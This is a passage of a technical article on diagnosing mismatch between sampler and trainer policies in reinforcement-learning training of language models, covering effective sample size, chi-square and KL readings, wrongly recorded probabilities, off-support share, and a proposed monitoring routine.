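At 3,000 tokens, the true ESS fraction is far below 0.3, but both capped readings pass. At 10,000 tokens, both raise an alarm, although the logged ESS is more than a thousand times too high.

Li suggests tightening the thresholds or switching to the geometric mean of the token ratios when the standard deviation is high or the ESS is low. Both changes raise the logged ESS without bringing the policies closer together. In the batch of 64, lowering the cap from 10 to 2 raises the ESS fraction from 0.51 to 0.99. A lower cap may still be the right choice because it reduces variance, but the higher ESS is not evidence that the mismatch has shrunk.

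Engineers can recover the uncapped token-level ESS from readings that verl already logs. Subtracting KL from $k_3$ leaves $\bar r-1$, so

$$\text{uncapped ESS fraction}=\frac{(1+k_3-\mathrm{KL})^2}{1+\chi^2_{\text{token}}}.$$

In the earlier batch of 1,000 tokens, one ratio is 50 and the rest are 1. With a cap of 2, verl would log an ESS fraction of 0.999, a largest weight of 2 and a KL of −0.004. But its token chi-square would be 2.5, and the formula gives the correct ESS fraction of 0.31. When the average ratio is 1, the chi-square limit of 1 equals an uncapped ESS fraction of one half, the resynchronization threshold that Li, Zhou and Lan tested.

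### Token-level readings on long responses

Token-level readings can be excellent even when the sequence weights are useless. In the log-normal example with 10,000 tokens, the per-token KL is 0.00045, less than 1/200 of the suggested limit, and the token chi-square is 0.0009. But the exact sequence chi-square is about 8,100. A typical batch of 512 responses would miss the largest weights and still give a sequence chi-square of roughly 20.

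Swift and verl log different quantities as the sequence chi-square. In verl, it is computed from the product of the token ratios. Swift uses their geometric mean, the compressed ratio from GSPO, to keep the value on a scale similar to the token-level one. In the same example, Swift's value would be about −0.0009, so it cannot show that the weights are uneven. Swift's sequence-level truncation also uses the geometric mean, so a cap of 2 would almost never apply.

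When verl corrects with sequence weights, it copies each response's weight to all of its tokens and calculates the ESS over tokens. A response of 10,000 tokens therefore counts ten times as much as one of 1,000, and a short response with an extreme weight barely lowers the ESS, even in the part of the calculation that the cap doesn't affect. Calculating the ESS from one uncapped weight per response avoids the distortions from both length and the cap.

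A sequence-level alarm is relevant to methods whose updates use sequence weights, such as VCPO, but it would have been a false alarm for the token-level corrections that Li and colleagues tested with an 8-bit sampler.

### Wrong recorded probabilities

All of these statistics are reliable only if the saved probability is the one the sampler used to draw the token. Fakoor and colleagues tested P3O with samplers at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature, so values below 1 favor likely tokens and values above 1 make rare tokens more common. The sampling engine saved probabilities computed before this scaling, and the trainer also ignored the temperature, so neither the ratios nor the ESS reflected the changed sampling distribution.

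Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.6, the sampler draws them 97.5% and 2.5% of the time. The correct ratios for the unscaled policy are 0.92 and 4.0, but both logged ratios are 1, so P3O does not tighten its cap or strengthen its pull toward the sampler.

At a temperature of 1.2, GRPO and P3O reached almost the same peak reward on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, about 0.70. GRPO's reward then fell from 0.567 at step 21 to 0.199 at step 23, while P3O's stayed above 0.56 through step 36. At 0.6, both methods peaked at step 13 and then collapsed. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, both collapsed at 0.6 and neither degraded at 1.2. Fakoor and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their default-temperature runs on the larger model used shorter responses, so temperature may not have caused every collapse. The runs do show that training can collapse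 even when the mismatch never enters the ratios.

Top-p filtering creates a similar error. It restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. If the policies otherwise agree and the filter keeps exactly 95% of the probability at each step, the correct ratio for each sampled token is 0.95. After 100 steps, the correct sequence weight is about 0.006, but the unfiltered probabilities give a weight of 1. Saving the filtered probabilities corrects the ratios and exposes the problem, because the average weight is then far below 1, but it does not restore the responses that the filter made impossible.

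Comparing the tokens' surprisal with the entropy of the distribution can reveal such errors. Surprisal is $-\log p$ for the sampled token, and entropy is its expected value if the token came from $p$. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. The average surprisal of the sampled tokens would be 0.16 at a temperature of 0.6 and 0.41 at 1.2. With 10,000 such tokens, the standard error is below 0.01, so either temperature would be easy to detect. The comparison works best right after the sampler has received new parameters, when staleness cannot explain a difference. Log perplexity in both libraries is already an average surprisal, so only the entropy, averaged in the same way, needs to be added.

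Li and colleagues list two more mismatches that engineers have to fix outside the optimizer. First, converting a response to text and back can split it into different tokens, so the trainer scores a different sequence from the one the sampler generated. Passing the token IDs directly avoids this. Second, if the system discards responses because of their rewards, or postpones the long ones, the batch is no longer a random sample from the behavior policy, even if every ratio is correct. Comparing the lengths and rewards of all generated responses with those of the responses that reach the optimizer would reveal this selection.

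### KL on the sampler's text

A KL divergence can also look normal because the code measures it on the wrong text. In the frozen-sampler runs on Qwen3-1.7B, the two DLC models that collapsed without resynchronization wrote answers of about 26 tokens. The model that collapsed despite capped token ratios and resynchronization kept writing until it reached the length limit. But on text from the sampler, the KL divergence between these models and on-policy training stayed at the level measured between two independent on-policy runs.

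Li and colleagues conclude that the change began after openings that the stale sampler did not write. The old and new models could agree on all the text in the test but behave very differently after an opening that only the new model produced. This KL covered the whole vocabulary at each position, so the problem did not come from measuring only sampled tokens.

Their alternative starts from the trained model's own responses. They sampled 256 responses to test prompts and calculated the KL divergence from the initial model $\pi_0$, which was also the frozen sampler's model. They then measured how much of it came from tokens that $\pi_0$ considered very unlikely:

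$$\text{off-support share}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t:\,\pi_0(y_t)<0.001}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_0(y_t)}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_0(y_t)}\right]}.$$

A token whose probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.9 adds 9.1 to both sums. The frozen sampler would produce that token, on average, once in 10,000 samples at the same position.

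The off-support share was at most 14% before the two DLC collapses and about 90% when they happened. With resynchronization, it stayed at or below 11%, and all three DLC runs remained above the untrained model's accuracy. Across the saved models, the share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the loss of accuracy, compared with 0.74 for the KL on the sampler's text. That difference is small, and a handful of runs on one puzzle task are not enough to set an alarm limit. A model may also learn something useful that its initial version almost never wrote, so a high share is a reason to read the responses before stopping the run.

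### Responses missing from the batch

A batch has no weights for responses it does not contain. Suppose the current policy writes a certain kind of response with probability $m$, while the behavior policy almost never does. If the saved probabilities are correct, the weights of the remaining responses average about $1-m$ in a large batch. In the earlier example where the batch missed the current policy's most likely response, every weight was 0.5. The ESS fraction was 1, but verl's sequence chi-square would be −0.75. A true chi-square divergence cannot be negative, so a negative value suggests that important weights are missing.

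Small gaps are harder to find. In the log-normal example, with 512 responses of 1,000 tokens each, the average weight has a standard error of 0.053, so a missing share of 5% can't be detected from one batch. Averaging over 25 batches with similar drift reduces the standard error to 0.011, which is small enough to detect the gap. With responses of 10,000 tokens, the average weight varies too much for this test. Capping the weights doesn't solve this, because the cap itself lowers the average.

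For a more direct check, an engineer can sample fresh responses from the current policy, score them under the behavior policy and count those whose sequence weight exceeds the batch size. For a batch of 512, these are responses that the behavior policy generates less than 1/512 as often as the current policy does. In the log-normal example, their share among fresh responses is practically zero at 1,000 tokens, 1% at 4,000 and 28% at 10,000. If none appears among 256 fresh responses, their true share is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. The check requires those 256 extra responses and the sampler's old parameters.

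### High effective sample size in Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) report in *Causal Judge Evaluation* estimates that failed despite a high ESS. They studied off-policy evaluation, which uses logged responses from one model to estimate how well another would score. Their logs contained answers by Llama 3.3 70B to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They used GPT-4.1 nano as a cheap judge and treated GPT-5's scores as correct.

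They combined the ESS with the Hill index and two measures of overlap. The Hill index $\alpha$ is the reciprocal of the tail shape $k$, so a value below 2 indicates infinite variance. The first overlap measure, target-typicality coverage, is the share of logged responses that would look ordinary under the new model, meaning that their average surprisal per token does not exceed the 90th percentile for the new model's own responses. The second, the Bhattacharyya affinity, compares the distributions of judge scores under the two models and equals 1 when the distributions are identical. They required coverage of at least 0.70 and affinity of at least 0.85.

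Their stabilization method replaced the raw weights with smoother ones that mostly rise or fall with the judge's score and have a mean of one. The table shows the method's effect.

| New policy | Raw ESS fraction | Stabilized ESS fraction | Raw tail shape $k$ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt | 26.2% | 99.0% | 0.93 | 79.6% |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 1.8 | 49.4% |
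| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.7% | 82.1% | 3.1 | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 7.7 | 25.6% |

After stabilization, all four tail shapes were below 0.1, so the ESS and the Hill index looked excellent. Yet the estimates ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Using fresh responses from each policy, scored by the judge after calibration against GPT-5, raised this to 94%. The stabilized weights did reduce the typical error of the estimated scores from 0.160 to 0.025, probably because nearly equal weights give about the same average for every policy. That average is close to the truth when most policies are similarly good, but it is useless for ranking them.

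Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure mainly to coverage. For a set of responses that has probability $a$ under the new policy and $b$ under the logged one, they derive a lower bound on the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}\ge\frac{\sigma\,a}{\sqrt{b\,n}}\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest noise in the scores within the set and $\chi^2$ compares the two policies inside it. The bound can apply only to the true weights, since an unweighted average has a small standard error whatever the coverage. They estimate that limited overlap inflates the standard errors for the three changed policies by factors of 24 to 61.

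Coverage explains only part of those factors. At the lowest coverage, 19%, the term $a/\sqrt b$ is $0.9/\sqrt{0.19}$, or about 2. If the reported factors are the product of the two terms in the bound, most of the inflation comes from the chi-square term, which measures how uneven the true weights are inside the set. The raw ESS fractions, all below 1%, were already evidence of this unevenness. The study therefore gives more support to the objection to calculating ESS after modifying the weights than to the claim that a high raw ESS is unsafe.

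The first row also shows an error in the probabilities. The model and prompt are the same on both sides of the comparison, so the raw ESS fraction should be 100%, not 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect inconsistent tokenization, randomness in the provider's software, or a difference between sampling and scoring. Comparing a model with itself in this way during training would expose engine mismatch, but not a temperature setting that is left out of both sets of probabilities.

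The coverage limit of 0.70 suits this benchmark, where the goal was to use 5,000 prompts to detect differences of about 0.02 between policies. Successive versions of a model in training are usually much more similar to each other than a 70-billion-parameter model is to a 405-billion-parameter one, so the limit may not carry over to training.

### A monitoring routine

The first step is to make sure the records are correct. For every token, the system should save the token ID, the version of the parameters that generated it, and its probability after temperature and filtering. Before training starts and after each software change, both engines should score the same responses with identical parameters. The surprisal test should also be run at this stage, because a wrong denominator invalidates all later readings.

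During training, the code should calculate the average weight, the ESS and the largest weight's share of the total before any capping, masking or normalization. It should use token ratios if the update weights tokens and sequence weights if it weights whole responses. Recording both levels helps with diagnosis, but only the level the update uses should trigger an automatic change. Where the trainer can score responses at the sampler's parameters, measuring the engine and staleness parts separately shows which one is growing. These measurements add little computation, as Li puts the overhead of verl's corrections and metrics at 1% to 3%.

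Detecting rare large weights requires readings over several batches, but averaging the ESS fractions of those batches can hide them. Suppose nine batches of 64 contain only weights of 1, and a tenth contains one weight of 30 and 63 weights of 1. The ten ESS fractions average 0.91, but pooling all 640 weights gives 0.45. Averaging can also hide large weights when a batch is split across processors. Fakoor and colleagues point out that in P3O, the same responses can produce a different ESS, and so a different update, depending on how the code groups them. Pooling makes sense only for batches with similar drift.

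| Reading | How often | Limit and its basis | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal minus entropy | At the start and after each parameter copy | Three standard errors from zero, a statistical convention | Correct the saved probabilities |
| Engine part at identical parameters | At the start and after software changes | KL of 0.1 or chi-square of 1, untested conventions | Repair the engine or raise its precision |
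| Token-level ESS fraction of the staleness part | Every batch | One half, tested in a few puzzle runs | Copy new parameters to the sampler and generate fresh responses |
| Sequence-level ESS fraction | Every batch | No tested alarm limit; compare with its on-policy value | Reduce the learning rate, as VCPO does |
| Average uncapped sequence weight | Pooled over about 25 batches | Three standard errors from 1, a statistical convention | Check the probabilities, then generate fresh responses |
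| k-hat of the sequence weights | Pooled over about 15 batches | Depends on sample size; tested in simulations and Bayesian models, not in this kind of training | Reduce the learning rate or the staleness |
| Fresh responses with weights above the batch size | 256 responses at regular intervals | No tested limit | Discard the old batch and generate fresh responses |
| Off-support share | The same 256 responses | No tested limit; at most 14% before two collapses and about 90% during them | Read the responses, then resynchronize or return to an earlier checkpoint |

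The numbers of batches are based on 512 responses per batch, and smaller batches need more of them. Three standard errors is a reasonable starting threshold, but a run with thousands of steps will occasionally cross it by chance, so a second alarm on new data is better evidence than a single alarm.

Different failures need different remedies. A lower learning rate slows further drift, but it does not even out the weights of existing responses or correct a wrong temperature. Fresh responses remove staleness, but if the sampler and trainer compute different probabilities from identical parameters, the mismatch remains because the same faulty engine generates the new responses. Once the model has collapsed after training on its own text, copying it to the sampler only produces more of that text, so it is safer to restore an earlier checkpoint and restart with more frequent sampler updates.
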